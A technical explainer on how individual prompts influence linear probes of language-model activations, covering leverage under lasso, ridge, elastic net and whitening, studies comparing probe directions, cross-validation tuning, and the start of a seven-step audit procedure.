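With more features than prompts, whitening gave every prompt the same ridge leverage. A lasso after PCA whitening makes the leverages differ by dropping some of the components. In a least-squares fit on the selected components, prompt i has leverage 1/n + Σ u_ij², summed over those components, so the prompts farthest from the mean on them rank highest. Because all the whitened components have the same variance, the lasso selects among them purely by their correlation with the labels. It may well select a direction in which the original activations hardly varied.

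### When changing one prompt changes the active set

The leverage formula holds J fixed, so it can miss a prompt's effect on which features the probe selects. Suppose prompt B's label is −1 and the probe uses raw features with λ = 61. The second feature's product with the labels is 60, just below λ, so the feature is inactive, and B's leverage is only the intercept's 0.01. By the formula, changing B's label to 1 should raise its fitted value by 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. But the change also raises the product to 68, which makes the feature active with a weight of 0.07, and B's fitted value rises by 0.30.

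Tibshirani and Taylor show that, in least squares, the lasso's vector of fitted values can't move farther than the vector of labels does, even if the active set changes. Changing one label by 2 therefore moves each fitted value by at most 2. This limit applies only to changes in the labels, with λ and the activations held fixed. The weights can move much farther if some features nearly duplicate each other.

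Jiao and Lee (2024), in *Assessment of Case Influence in the Lasso*, calculate the exact effect of deleting an observation without refitting from scratch. They multiply its squared residual by a case weight ω and reduce ω from 1 to 0. At ω = 1 the fit uses all the data, and at ω = 0 the observation is gone. While the active set stays the same, the observation's residual is

(full-data residual)/(1 − (1 − ω)h_i).

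As ω falls, the algorithm finds each point at which an active weight reaches zero or an inactive feature's product with the residuals reaches λ or −λ. At each one, it updates the active set and recalculates h_i. If it reaches ω = 0 without any update, the usual formula for Cook's distance, with leverage computed on the active features, is exact.

They also use that formula as an approximation when the active set does change, which avoids following the path. The approximation tracked the exact distances well in a data set of 97 prostate-cancer patients with eight features. The largest errors were for patients whose deletion changed the active set. Jiao and Lee expect the approximation to work well when observations greatly outnumber features, and expect the active set to change more often when there are many features. Probes often have far more features than prompts, so the approximation is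 likely to be least reliable for them.

An exact calculation need not take long. Jiao and Lee estimate that, for one value of λ and at least as many observations as features, their method takes about 1/n of the time needed to refit the lasso n times. *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso* (2025) gives another method for least squares, which computes the leave-one-out fits over a range of λ. It updates a matrix factorization as features enter and leave the model instead of recomputing it from scratch. Neither method applies directly to a logistic probe, but with 500 prompts it is usually practical to refit the probe 500 times, leaving out a different prompt each time.

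An observation's influence can rise and then fall as the lasso penalty λ grows. In one of Jiao and Lee's examples, the last of ten observations is at (0, 4) and has a residual of zero in the unpenalized fit, so deleting it doesn't change that fit. A light penalty shrinks the second feature's weight, which gives the observation a residual while it still has high leverage, so its influence rises. Its influence falls again as the weight approaches zero. An auditor who checked only the unpenalized probe or only a heavily penalized one would miss this influence.

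### Counting changes in selection

Cook's distance measures changes in the fitted values, which may be small even if the probe swaps one feature for another. That swap matters to a team that wants to interpret the selected features. Rajaratnam, Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Influence Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Lasso Regression*, proposed four measures of how deleting an observation affects lasso selection. One of them, DF(LASSO), counts the features that enter or leave the active set. If deleting a prompt replaces feature 7 with feature 12, DF(LASSO) is 2, regardless of the size of the weights.

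Zhang, Asgharian and Lindquist (2024), in *Detection of Multiple Influential Observations on Model Selection*, extend this count to other feature-selection methods and to logistic regression. They show that its distribution approaches a mixture of binomial distributions as the number of features grows, and use this to choose cut-offs. They also combine it with clustering to find groups of influential observations. In brain-imaging data from a pain study, their method found two that earlier analyses had missed.

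Jiao and Lee tested their exact Cook's distance by adding one unusual observation to simulated data. Four features were relevant, and every feature had a variance of 1. In the runs below, they set one of the unusual observation's features to 3 and moved its response 3 noise standard deviations above its expected value. The table shows how often the method flagged it in 1,000 simulations.

| Observations | Features | Extreme value on a relevant feature | Extreme value on an irrelevant feature |
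|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 100% | 94% |
| 50 | 10 | 97% | 85% |
| 200 | 200 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 500 | 71% | 27% |

The lasso usually selects the relevant feature, so an extreme value on that feature gives the observation high leverage. An extreme value on an irrelevant feature usually has no effect on leverage. When an observation was unusual only in this second way, the method flagged it at most 7% of the time, even with a feature value of 5. This is correct behaviour for an influence measure, but the method will miss some unusual prompts as a result.

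The method flagged about 5% of the ordinary observations by design. Its cut-off depends on the variance of all the Cook's distances, so one extremely influential observation can raise the cut-off and hide others. Jiao and Lee suggest leaving each observation out of the variance used to judge it.

They also compared their Cook's distance with the best-performing measure from Rajaratnam and colleagues, using 50 observations and 1,000 features. When the feature value and the response shift were both 5, the detection rates were 92% for Cook's distance and 96% for the other measure. When both were 2, the rates fell to 23% and 11%. Neither method is dependable for moderately unusual observations when there are far more features than observations.

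### Several outliers at once

Deleting one prompt at a time can miss the influence of several similar prompts that pull the probe in the same direction, because the others remain after each deletion. This could happen with the six source-code prompts in the opening deception example.

*Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* tests an "adaptive Cook's distance" on groups of outliers. The method fits a separate lasso around each observation, with nearby observations counting more. It then finds the main direction shared by these local weight vectors and measures how far each observation's vector is from it. An observation counts as influential if its distance is more than two standard deviations above the mean distance.

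The first simulation has 100 observations and ten features. Five of the observations are outliers, centred 5 units from the rest on every feature and with skewed noise in their responses. The second has 200 features, stronger correlations and ten outliers. In both simulations, the adaptive distance detected a larger share of the outliers than DF(LASSO) or Jiao and Lee's method, although the paper shows the rates only as box plots. In one data set with independent features, it flagged all five outliers and no ordinary observations. DF(LASSO) flagged all five but also some ordinary observations, and Jiao and Lee's method missed one outlier.

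These outliers are far away on every feature, which makes them easier to find than a prompt that is unusual in only a few directions. The method's local weighting also might not make the fits local on language-model activations. Each observation's weight is proportional to exp(−distance/τ²), where τ is the average distance between observations. With 4,000 standardized features, τ is about 89, so an observation at the average distance gets 99% as much weight as one at distance zero.

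### How much do selected features depend on a few prompts?

Influential observations can change which features a lasso selects at a given λ. *High-dimensional influence measure* points out that they can also change the λ chosen by cross-validation, and therefore the whole fit. A deletion test with λ held fixed would miss this second effect. *An algorithm-based multiple detection influence measure for high dimensional regression using expectile* (2021) reports that leaving influential observations in simulated data made the lasso miss relevant features and select irrelevant ones.

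Jiao and Lee studied which features the lasso selects in a data set with 442 diabetes patients and ten features. They chose λ by cross-validation 1,000 times, splitting the patients differently each time, and then repeated this after removing the roughly 5% of patients that their method flagged. The table shows how often the lasso selected each of five features.

| Feature | All patients | After removal |
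|---|---|---|
| High-density lipoprotein | 80% | 100% |
| Ratio of total cholesterol to high-density lipoprotein | 53% | 3% |
| Total cholesterol | 100% | 52% |
| Low-density lipoprotein | 33% | 66% |
| Age | 33% | 46% |

They conclude that removing a few influential patients made feature selection more consistent. That is true of the first two features, which have a correlation of −0.74 and had been competing for selection. But selection became less consistent for total cholesterol, which went from being selected every time to about half the time, and for age, whose selection rate also moved closer to 50%. The stronger evidence for their conclusion is that the chosen λ varied less than half as much after removal. Prediction error on held-out patients barely changed, so test performance wouldn't have revealed that a few patients were affecting the selection.

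Results can be even less stable when there are more features than observations. *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* uses 71 measurements of vitamin production in bacteria, with the activity of 4,088 genes as features. The paper removes the observations flagged by each method, then repeatedly selects genes from random subsamples using SCAD, a penalty like the lasso that shrinks large weights less. Three genes appeared in at least half of the subsamples after removal guided by the adaptive distance, and three different genes did after removal guided by Jiao and Lee's method. A probe with a few hundred prompts and thousands of correlated features could be just as sensitive to which prompts a team removes.

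### Elastic net

An elastic net combines a lasso penalty of strength λ₁ with a ridge penalty of strength λ₂. Tibshirani and Taylor's formula for its degrees of freedom implies that a prompt's least-squares leverage is its ridge leverage on the active features, 1/n + x_iJᵀ(X_JᵀX_J + λ₂I)⁻¹x_iJ. A feature's scale therefore affects both whether it is active and how much leverage remains along it. In the two-prompt example with λ₁ = 50 and λ₂ = 100, both raw features are active, and A and B have leverages of 0.089 and 0.080 beyond the intercept's 1/n. After standardizing, A's falls to zero and B's stays at 0.080. Rotation still matters because of the lasso penalty. The ridge penalty makes the solution unique, which helps when features nearly duplicate each other. If two features are identical, a lasso can put all the weight on either one, while an elastic net with λ₂ above zero always divides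 it equally between them.

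## What experiments show about low-variance directions

A ridge penalty on raw activations lowers the leverage of prompts that stand out along low-variance directions, and whitening restores it. Whether restoring it is useful depends on whether those directions contain mostly noise or the property the probe is supposed to detect.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about low-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues find that whitening makes probes rely less on misleading shortcuts. Emneby, Yocum and Allen find in *Pretty Linear Liars* that unpenalized probes rely on low-variance directions that the model doesn't use.

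Neither probe study measures leverage, and no published study appears to have measured the leverage of individual prompts on a language-model probe. The closest work is *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026), which uses leverage to set the width of prediction intervals on tabular data. On one data set, standardizing and whitening gave identical results, as expected, because neither changes unpenalized leverage. On another, keeping only 20 principal components made the leverages more uniform. Any link between the two probe studies and leverage is therefore an inference, and the leverage calculations below do not come from those studies.

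### A shortcut with high variance

Holstege and colleagues first tested whitening on synthetic data with 1,000 training examples. Each example has a label and a second attribute, both either 1 or −1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the training examples but only 50% of the test examples, so a probe that relies on it does well in training and no better than chance at test.

The core feature is the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The spurious feature is the attribute plus the same amount of noise, with the sum multiplied by 5. The other features are independent noise. With 2,000 features in total, the variances are about 25 for the spurious feature, 1 for the core feature and 0.2 for each noise feature.

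A logistic probe on the raw features relied heavily on the spurious feature and used the noise features to fit the 10% of examples where the spurious feature doesn't match the label. It did badly on the test set once there were enough noise features to fit those examples. After whitening, the probe was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples, and still far better than the raw probe when there were more.

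These results depend on the nonlinear shrinkage described earlier. Exact whitening failed when there were about as many noise features as examples. The paper explains this with a theorem about exact whitening when there are more noise features than examples. For the values above, the theorem implies that the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the size of each score and the spurious feature about 0.02. The noise features add a random error to every test score, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 when there are twice as many noise features as examples. When there are only 1% more noise features than examples, the standard deviation is about 1, which is about as large as the core feature's contribution.

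### Leverage where the shortcut fails

The examples whose attribute disagrees with their label are unusual in the same way as beam 4. Neither their core feature nor their spurious feature is extreme, but the two features have a correlation of 0.79, and these examples have a combination that goes against this correlation.

We can calculate how much this affects leverage in a simplified version with only the core and spurious features, fitted by least squares to 1,000 examples. The table shows the ratio of a typical disagreeing example's leverage to a typical agreeing example's, excluding the intercept's share.

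| Features | λ = 0 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 8.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Standardized | 8.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Whitened | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

Without a penalty, an example that contradicts the shortcut has 8.6 times the leverage of one that agrees with it. A ridge penalty on raw or standardized features removes most of that advantage, while whitening preserves it at every λ. This may partly explain why whitening helps, since only the examples that contradict the shortcut show which of the two features matters. It can't be the full explanation, because exact whitening makes every leverage equal when there are thousands of noise features, yet the whitened probe still did well when the noise features greatly outnumbered the examples.

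### Results on image and text benchmarks

Holstege and colleagues then fitted probes to the final layer of networks that they had fine-tuned on three standard benchmarks:

- **Waterbirds** asks whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
- **CelebA** asks whether a person has blond hair, which is much more common among the women in the data than among the men.
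- **MultiNLI** asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "not" are more common in contradictions.

The main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the probe's lowest accuracy on any group of test examples that share a label and an attribute, such as waterbirds on land.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over raw features and by 23.6 points over standardized ones, so standardizing lowered accuracy by about 10 points relative to raw features. Whitening also gave a statistically significant improvement on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Results were similar with newer networks, except that standardizing did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

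Holstege and colleagues tuned the penalty λ separately for each kind of preprocessing, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of whitening at a fixed λ. They chose λ from 24 values by accuracy on a validation set, weighting the classes equally. The validation set contained the same shortcut as the training set, so this procedure doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

Holstege and colleagues also measured the variance of each probe's scores relative to the squared length of its weight vector. The raw probes pointed along the highest-variance directions, the whitened probes along much lower-variance ones, and the standardized probes fell in between. The same pattern appeared on MultiNLI, but the shift to lower-variance directions didn't improve worst-group accuracy there. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature in that dataset, and that a probe may need it to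 recognize a contradiction. They acknowledge that whitening helps only if the shortcut has high variance.

Whitening helped less when the method already corrected for shortcuts. Deep Feature Reweighting, for example, fits the probe to a sample with equal numbers of examples from every group. Whitening improved its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two benchmarks. A balanced sample already contains more examples that contradict the shortcut, so the leverage of each one matters less.

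### Earlier evidence that whitening hurts

Before these experiments, the best-known result on whitening and generalization was negative. Wadia and colleagues trained several kinds of model with and without whitening on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their linear models used 512 features from an untrained convolutional network, which resembles probing. The whitened versions trained faster, but their best test accuracy was always lower. Small neural networks trained on whitened images were still 20% behind at the largest data set size. Wadia and colleagues warn that whitening can hurt even with ten times as many examples as features.

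Wadia and colleagues stopped training when the validation loss was lowest, so whitening could change the linear models' predictions even when there were more examples than features. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, so early stopping limits how much the model uses low-variance ones. After whitening, the model learns all directions at the same rate, so if the low-variance directions are mostly noise, it fits the noise as quickly as the signal.

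The same reasoning gives a formula for leverage. For least squares trained from zero by gradient descent with very small steps, the leverage of example i after time t is

h_i(t) = 1/n + Σ_j u_ij² (1 − exp(−t s_j²)).

The factor in brackets plays the same role as s_j²/(s_j² + λ) in a ridge fit. When a direction has reached 63% of its final leverage, a direction with a hundredth of the variance has reached only 1% of its own. Early stopping therefore reduces the leverage of much the same prompts as a ridge penalty, and whitening restores it.

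Wadia and colleagues tested on images from the same distribution as the training set, where a shortcut that works in training also works at test. Holstege and colleagues looked at the groups where the shortcut fails, and argue that the variance information that whitening destroys leads probes to the shortcut. Both results can therefore be right. Wadia and colleagues also found that a compromise could work better than either extreme. In one experiment, an intermediate mixture of ordinary gradient descent and a second-order method that acts like whitening reached a lower test loss than gradient descent alone.

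### Directions that a probe uses and the model doesn't

Emneby and colleagues asked whether a model uses the direction that a probe finds. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts that name a person and end with "was born in 19", so that the model's next token is the decade digit. They recorded the 4,096-dimensional activation at the last token of the name in layer 8 and fitted least-squares probes to predict the person's true birth year.

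To test a direction, the researchers took two prompts about people born in different decades, such as the 1920s and the 1980s. They replaced the component of the first prompt's activation along that direction with the second's, then let the model continue. If the model uses that direction to determine birth year, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted decade and the second person's decade, with decades numbered from 0 to 9.

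The comparison method was Distributed Alignment Search, which finds a direction by gradient descent on the results of these interventions. A second experiment repeated the comparison on a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. In this experiment, the probe predicts the probabilities of the three states, and the correct output after any intervention is known exactly.

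| Model | Direction from | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | Training on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 |
| Small transformer | Unpenalized probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Small transformer | Ridge probe, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 |
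| Small transformer | Training on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 |

In both models, the unpenalized probe had the lowest prediction loss, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect on the model. Llama-2-7B had a loss of 13.7 with no intervention, and intervening along the ridge probe's direction roughly halved this to 7.1. The ridge direction was 26 degrees from the direction trained on interventions, compared with 85 degrees for the unpenalized probe. It still gave only partial control, because a loss of 7.1 corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 decades.

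Their explanation uses a formula for the weight along each principal direction, which is the direction's covariance with birth year divided by the sum of its variance and λ/n. Even a direction unrelated to birth year has some covariance with it by chance. With n = 8,000 prompts and birth year scaled to unit variance, an unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically gets an unpenalized weight of about 0.11, and one with a standard deviation of 10 gets about 0.001. A penalty of λ = 10,000 reduces the first weight to 0.0009 and barely changes the second.

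Too strong a penalty also made the interventions in Llama-2-7B less effective. The best ridge probe put little weight on the top principal component, even though that component's variance of 25,570 was about 6,700 times the variance along the probe's own direction.

### What the published losses imply about leverage

In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues fitted the unpenalized probe to 80% of the prompts, or 6,400. The probe has 4,097 parameters, so its average leverage was 4,097/6,400, or 0.64. Its loss on those prompts was 0.05. If every prompt had about the average leverage, dividing the residuals by 1 − 0.64 would give a held-out loss near 0.05/0.36², or 0.39. They measured 0.38.

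The ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The same calculation in reverse gives an average leverage of about 0.02, though it could be as high as about 0.04 because the reported losses are rounded. The penalty therefore seems to have removed well over 90% of the total leverage.

Much of the leverage that the penalty removed was probably along directions unrelated to birth year. Emneby and colleagues found that 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Without a penalty, each principal direction contributes equally to the total leverage, so about 97% of the total, excluding the intercept's share, lay along directions with no clear relation to birth year. Ranking these prompts by unpenalized leverage would therefore mostly rank them by how unusual they were along those directions.

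Exact whitening wouldn't have helped. The probe would have had the same direction at every λ as it has without a penalty, and the intervention test depends only on direction, so the loss would have stayed at 13.7.

### How far the intervention results go

Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge probe's λ by intervention loss on the same data they report, which somewhat favours that probe in the comparison with directions trained on interventions. But that choice can't explain why the unpenalized probe failed. They also searched for an effective direction among combinations of the 100 principal components with the most weight in the unpenalized Llama-2-7B probe, and found none.

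A held-out test would have revealed the problem in Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalized probe's loss of 0.38 was worse than the ridge probe's 0.28. It would not have revealed it in the small transformer, because the unpenalized probe predicted held-out sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, even though the unpenalized probe's direction had almost no effect on the model's output.

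The small transformer may be a special case. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. The activations came from the model's final LayerNorm, whose outputs have one direction with no variance apart from rounding error. If these are the same direction, dropping it before fitting would have removed most of that weight. Emneby and colleagues do not establish where the covariance along such directions comes from. This explanation doesn't apply to the Llama-2-7B activations, which came from the residual stream.

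The study covers only one language model, and its theory applies to least-squares probes, which predict a number. Most probes are logistic classifiers, and the study names a logistic version as the next step.

### Low variance compared with what?

The two studies differ in their aims and methods. Holstege and colleagues wanted classification that stays accurate when a shortcut fails. They used logistic probes with a tuned ridge penalty and mostly studied images. Emneby and colleagues wanted a direction that changes the model's behaviour, and they compared probes trained with and without a ridge penalty.

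The two experiments also differ in what counts as low variance. In the synthetic data, the shortcut has a variance of about 25, the useful feature 1, and each noise feature 0.2. In Llama-2-7B, the top principal component has a variance of 25,570, the two directions that work about 4 to 8, and the one that doesn't 0.02. In both cases, the useful directions have far less variance than the largest one and far more than the least useful ones. A probe trained on raw activations can neglect them in favour of a high-variance shortcut, while an exactly whitened or unpenalized probe can fail to distinguish them from thousands of noisy directions.

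This suggests restoring the leverage of prompts that stand out along middle-variance directions while suppressing the lowest-variance ones. Shrinkage does this, as does whitening with a constant ε added to the variances, so the two recommendations conflict only if whitening is exact. For example, with 8,000 prompts, whitening with ε = 2.5 and fitting with λ = 8,000 gives exactly the direction that Emneby and colleagues got from raw features at λ = 10,000.

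The number of noise directions matters as well as their variance. A noise direction typically has a sample correlation of about 1/√n with the label, whatever its variance. That is only 0.011 for 8,000 prompts, but 4,096 such directions together can account for about half of the label's variance in the fitting set. The core feature in the synthetic data stands out easily after whitening because its correlation with the label is 0.995, but a weaker signal spread over many directions might not.

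*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It compares ordinary gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step in much the same way as whitening. Gradient descent has less bias when the signal is spread evenly over the features, while natural gradient descent does better when the signal is concentrated in low-variance directions.

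### Where language models keep information

The best choice therefore depends on where the model represents the property. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) shows how much this can differ between models. It compares probes trained to identify which of ten languages a word belongs to. One probe used the principal directions that together explain 98% of the variance, and another used only the remaining directions.

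In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, the first probe fell to about 9% accuracy, roughly chance, while the second reached at least 99%. A ridge penalty heavy enough to suppress the last 2% of the variance would have removed every prompt's leverage along the directions that identify the language. In the OPT and XGLM models, the first probe did nearly as well at every layer as a probe on the full activation, and the second did poorly.

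*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports another signal outside the main directions. After a model was fine-tuned on two data sets in turn, a linear probe could identify which one the model had seen more recently, even though the two groups of activations overlapped completely along the first two principal components. This is weaker evidence, because those components together explained less than 13% of the variance, so the signal could still be in directions of fairly high variance.

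By contrast, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that keeping only 64 principal components barely affected its difference-in-means probes, which use the difference between the two classes' average activations as their direction. Such a probe weights each direction by its covariance with the label, so dropping low-variance directions would change its scores little even if those directions separated the classes well. The paper then used the same 64 components for its logistic probes, which could have made use of the rest.

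Some evidence suggests that the information a model uses has fairly high variance. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained small networks to report two hidden variables through a linear readout. The readout recovered both variables perfectly with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. But the variables accounted for 99% of the variance in the network's features with weight decay and 78% without it. Reading a variable from a low-variance direction takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the network to represent the variable along high-variance directions.

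Kutluozen and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in DINOv3, an image model. Probes recovered object positions with an R² of 0.88, although the positions accounted for only 18% of the variance in the activations. The top 17 of 768 principal components contained 90% of that share, so little of it was in the lowest-variance directions. They didn't test language models, and the multilingual results show that this pattern doesn't always hold there.

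### Reading a property and changing it

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether it would follow the user or the system prompt when their instructions conflicted. At its best layer, the raw difference in class means had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, barely above the 0.80 from surface features of the prompts. Multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance raised the best accuracy to 0.97, compared with 0.92 for a logistic probe.

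That correction amounts to whitening the activations before taking the difference in means. If the covariance matrix has full rank and isn't regularized, the correction gives the same direction as unpenalized least squares. Directions found by that method had no effect in Emneby and colleagues' experiments, so high accuracy doesn't show that intervening along the corrected direction would work.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the raw difference in means to trace how a model builds up a concept, because earlier work found that this direction affects model outputs more than a logistic probe's does. It uses the covariance-corrected direction only to measure accuracy, and computes it within the top 200 principal components, which leaves out the lowest-variance directions.

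A team building a detector should test whitening with shrinkage on prompts where a likely shortcut fails. If the team wants a steering direction, it should start from raw activations with a ridge penalty and choose the penalty strength λ by how interventions along the resulting direction affect the model. The two probes will probably have different high-leverage prompts, even when trained on the same prompts and labels.

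## How to compare pipelines and find the prompts that dominate

Suppose a team fits one probe to raw activations and another to standardized ones, both with scikit-learn's default of C = 1, to see whether standardizing changed which prompts dominate. The same C regularizes the two probes by different amounts, so any difference in leverage could come from the preprocessing or from the change in effective penalty.

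### Matching effective degrees of freedom

In the two-prompt example, a ridge penalty of λ = 100 leaves 1.49 effective degrees of freedom on raw features but only 1.00 on standardized ones, excluding the intercept. For a fair comparison, the team can choose λ separately for each pipeline so that the effective degrees of freedom are equal. The two standardized features each have s_j² = 100, so matching the raw features requires 200/(100 + λ) = 1.49, which gives λ ≈ 34.

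| Fit | λ | Effective degrees of freedom | Leverage of A | Leverage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 100 | 1.49 | 0.089 | 0.080 |
| Standardized, same λ | 100 | 1.00 | 0.045 | 0.080 |
| Standardized, matched | 34 | 1.49 | 0.067 | 0.119 |

With the same λ, standardizing seems to halve A's leverage and leave B's unchanged. The matched comparison shows that standardizing moves leverage from A to B. B ranks first on standardized features in both comparisons, so penalty strength does not explain the reordering.

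The λ values can be much further apart than this. If every raw feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, λ = 1 on the raw features is the same penalty as λ = 100 on the standardized ones.

For least squares, the effective degrees of freedom fall steadily as λ grows, so bisection can find the matching λ with one singular value decomposition per pipeline. A logistic probe needs a new fit at each λ because the weights w_i change. Its effective degrees of freedom may also rise and then fall as λ grows, so it is safer to search a grid of λ values than to use bisection. On separable prompts, they tend to the number of linearly independent support vectors as λ shrinks, which can be lower than their value at a moderate λ. For a lasso probe, the effective degrees of freedom change in whole steps, so the match may only be approximate.

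Matching isolates the effect of preprocessing, but a team would normally tune λ separately for each pipeline it might deploy, as Holstege and colleagues did. The two comparisons can give different results. If validation data favoured λ = 10 for the raw probe in the example, B would have higher leverage (0.145) than A (0.090), as it does on standardized features. An audit of a deployed probe should use the tuned λ, and the matched comparison can then help explain any differences between pipelines.

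### High-leverage prompts also affect the choice of λ

For ridge regression, a team can tune λ by leave-one-out cross-validation without refitting n times. Hellton and colleagues write the leave-one-out error as

CV(λ) = (1/n) Σ_i (e_i/(1 − h_i(λ)))²,

where e_i is prompt i's residual in the full fit and e_i/(1 − h_i) is its error when left out. A leverage of 0.9 multiplies the squared residual by 100, while a leverage of 0.1 multiplies it by only 1.23. High-leverage prompts can therefore have a large say in which λ gives the lowest error.

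The five-prompt example from the first section shows how large this effect can be. The feature values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and labels A are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Prompt 5 has a leverage of 0.92, but its residual in the unpenalized fit is zero. The next table gives the mean squared leave-one-out error with and without prompt 5.

| λ | All five prompts | Prompt 5 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
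| 5 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Very large | 0.38 | 0.33 |

With all five prompts, the error is lowest without a penalty. If we delete prompt 5, the error keeps falling as λ grows, so tuning would choose the largest available penalty and shrink the slope almost to zero. Prompt 5 therefore determines whether the tuned probe makes much use of the feature, even though it has no influence on the fit at λ = 0.

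Generalized cross-validation, a common alternative, divides every residual by one minus the average leverage (Luo, Li and Sur, 2024, *ROTI-GCV*). On the same five prompts, it gives λ ≈ 44 instead of 0. At that λ, the leave-one-out error on prompt 5 is 0.67, but generalized cross-validation gives 0.40 because it uses the average leverage instead of that prompt's unusually high leverage.

Neither method is reliable for every set of prompts. Luo and colleagues explain that in high-dimensional ridge regression, both can fail to converge to the true out-of-sample error when samples depend on each other or features have heavy tails. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) finds that earlier extensions of generalized cross-validation to dependent data are also biased, and derives a correction. Prompts written from a shared template are likely to be dependent,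 and leaving out one of them keeps its near-copies in the fit. A simple precaution is to leave out all prompts from the same template together.

For a logistic probe, the deletion formula gives an approximate leave-one-out logit,

z_i − (h_i/w_i)(y_i − p_i)/(1 − h_i),

and a team can choose λ by the log loss of these logits. As before, the most influential prompts need actual refits.

### Shrinkers and expanders

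Hellton and colleagues study how individual observations affect the λ chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation. They vary the weight on one observation's squared error in the cross-validation sum, keep the other weights equal, and plot the best λ against that weight. They call the observation a shrinker if more weight on it raises the best λ, which gives a simpler model, and an expander if more weight lowers the best λ.

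At the chosen λ, the slopes of the squared leave-one-out errors with respect to λ sum to zero, so under a slightly heavier penalty, the decreases in some errors would offset the increases in others. Giving more weight to an observation whose error would decrease raises the chosen λ, which makes that observation a shrinker. The steepness of its curve of λ against weight is proportional to how fast its squared error changes with λ.

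Hellton and colleagues simulated outcomes for 40 cell samples, using the activity of 19,411 genes as features. Adding a large negative residual to one sample made it a clear expander, and adding a large positive residual made the same sample a clear shrinker. In the second case, removing a different sample changed λ more than removing this one, so a test that only removed observations would have ranked the other sample first.

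An earlier version of the paper shows that an ordinary observation can become a shrinker because of its neighbours. Hellton and colleagues put back a sample they had left out, with features similar to the expander's but a much less extreme outcome. The sample became a shrinker by counteracting the expander.

The same thing happens in real body-fat data from 252 men. Observation 39 has measurements far from everyone else's and is the strongest expander. Giving it three to four times its normal weight drives the best λ to zero. Observation 221 is the strongest shrinker, although it is close to the average man and has neither high leverage nor a large residual. Hellton and colleagues explain that it mainly counteracts observation 39. The lasso diagnostics of Rajaratnam and colleagues ranked it only seventh among the observations they flagged. Ranking observations by leverage times residual would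 probably miss it too.

These curves are quick to compute, but they don't show the full effect of deleting a prompt. Setting a prompt's weight to zero removes its error from the sum, but the prompt stays in the fits that predict the others. In the five-prompt example, λ = 0 is still the best choice after removing only prompt 5's error. The best choice switches to a very heavy penalty only when prompt 5 is also removed from the other fits.

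Ogueda and Osorio (2025), in *Influence diagnostics for ridge regression using the Kullback-Leibler divergence*, deleted observations and chose λ again by generalized cross-validation. In a data set of 13 cement samples, observation 10 has unusually high leverage, but deleting it lowered λ by only 5%, while deleting observation 8 lowered it by 36%. High leverage alone therefore doesn't identify the observations that most affect λ.

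A large change in λ can also correspond to a small change in effective degrees of freedom. In Hellton and colleagues' second data set, on plant growth in 45 soil samples, deleting observation 12 lowered λ by 84% but raised the effective degrees of freedom by less than 6%, from 5.06 to 5.35. They recommend looking at effective degrees of freedom when there are many features, because λ is harder to interpret.

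Even so, the leverage in one direction can change a lot while the total barely changes. The plant model has six coefficients, including a penalized intercept. If the penalty barely affects five of the six directions, the sixth went from keeping about 6% of its leverage to keeping about 35%. The intercept rose from 122 to 529, and the coefficient on salinity went from −8.8 to −23.6. An audit should therefore record λ, the effective degrees of freedom and the change in predictions.

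### An audit in seven steps

The steps below assume a ridge logistic probe with a few hundred prompts and thousands of features.

1. **Set aside held-out prompts.** Keep prompts from the same template on the same side of the split. Include the kinds of prompt that matter in deployment, such as source code in the opening deception example.

2. **Fit each full pipeline.** A pipeline includes the centring, scaling or whitening, the choice of λ and the probe itself. Estimate all of these from the fitting prompts alone. Fit each pipeline once with its tuned λ and once with matched effective degrees of freedom.

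3. **Compute the leverages.** When d is much larger than n, use the n by n Gram matrix instead of the d by d curvature matrix. Let G be the Gram matrix of the rows √w_i (x_i − x̃), where x̃ is the weighted mean activation. The leverages are

   h_i = w_i/Σ_l w_l + [G(G + λI)⁻¹]_ii.

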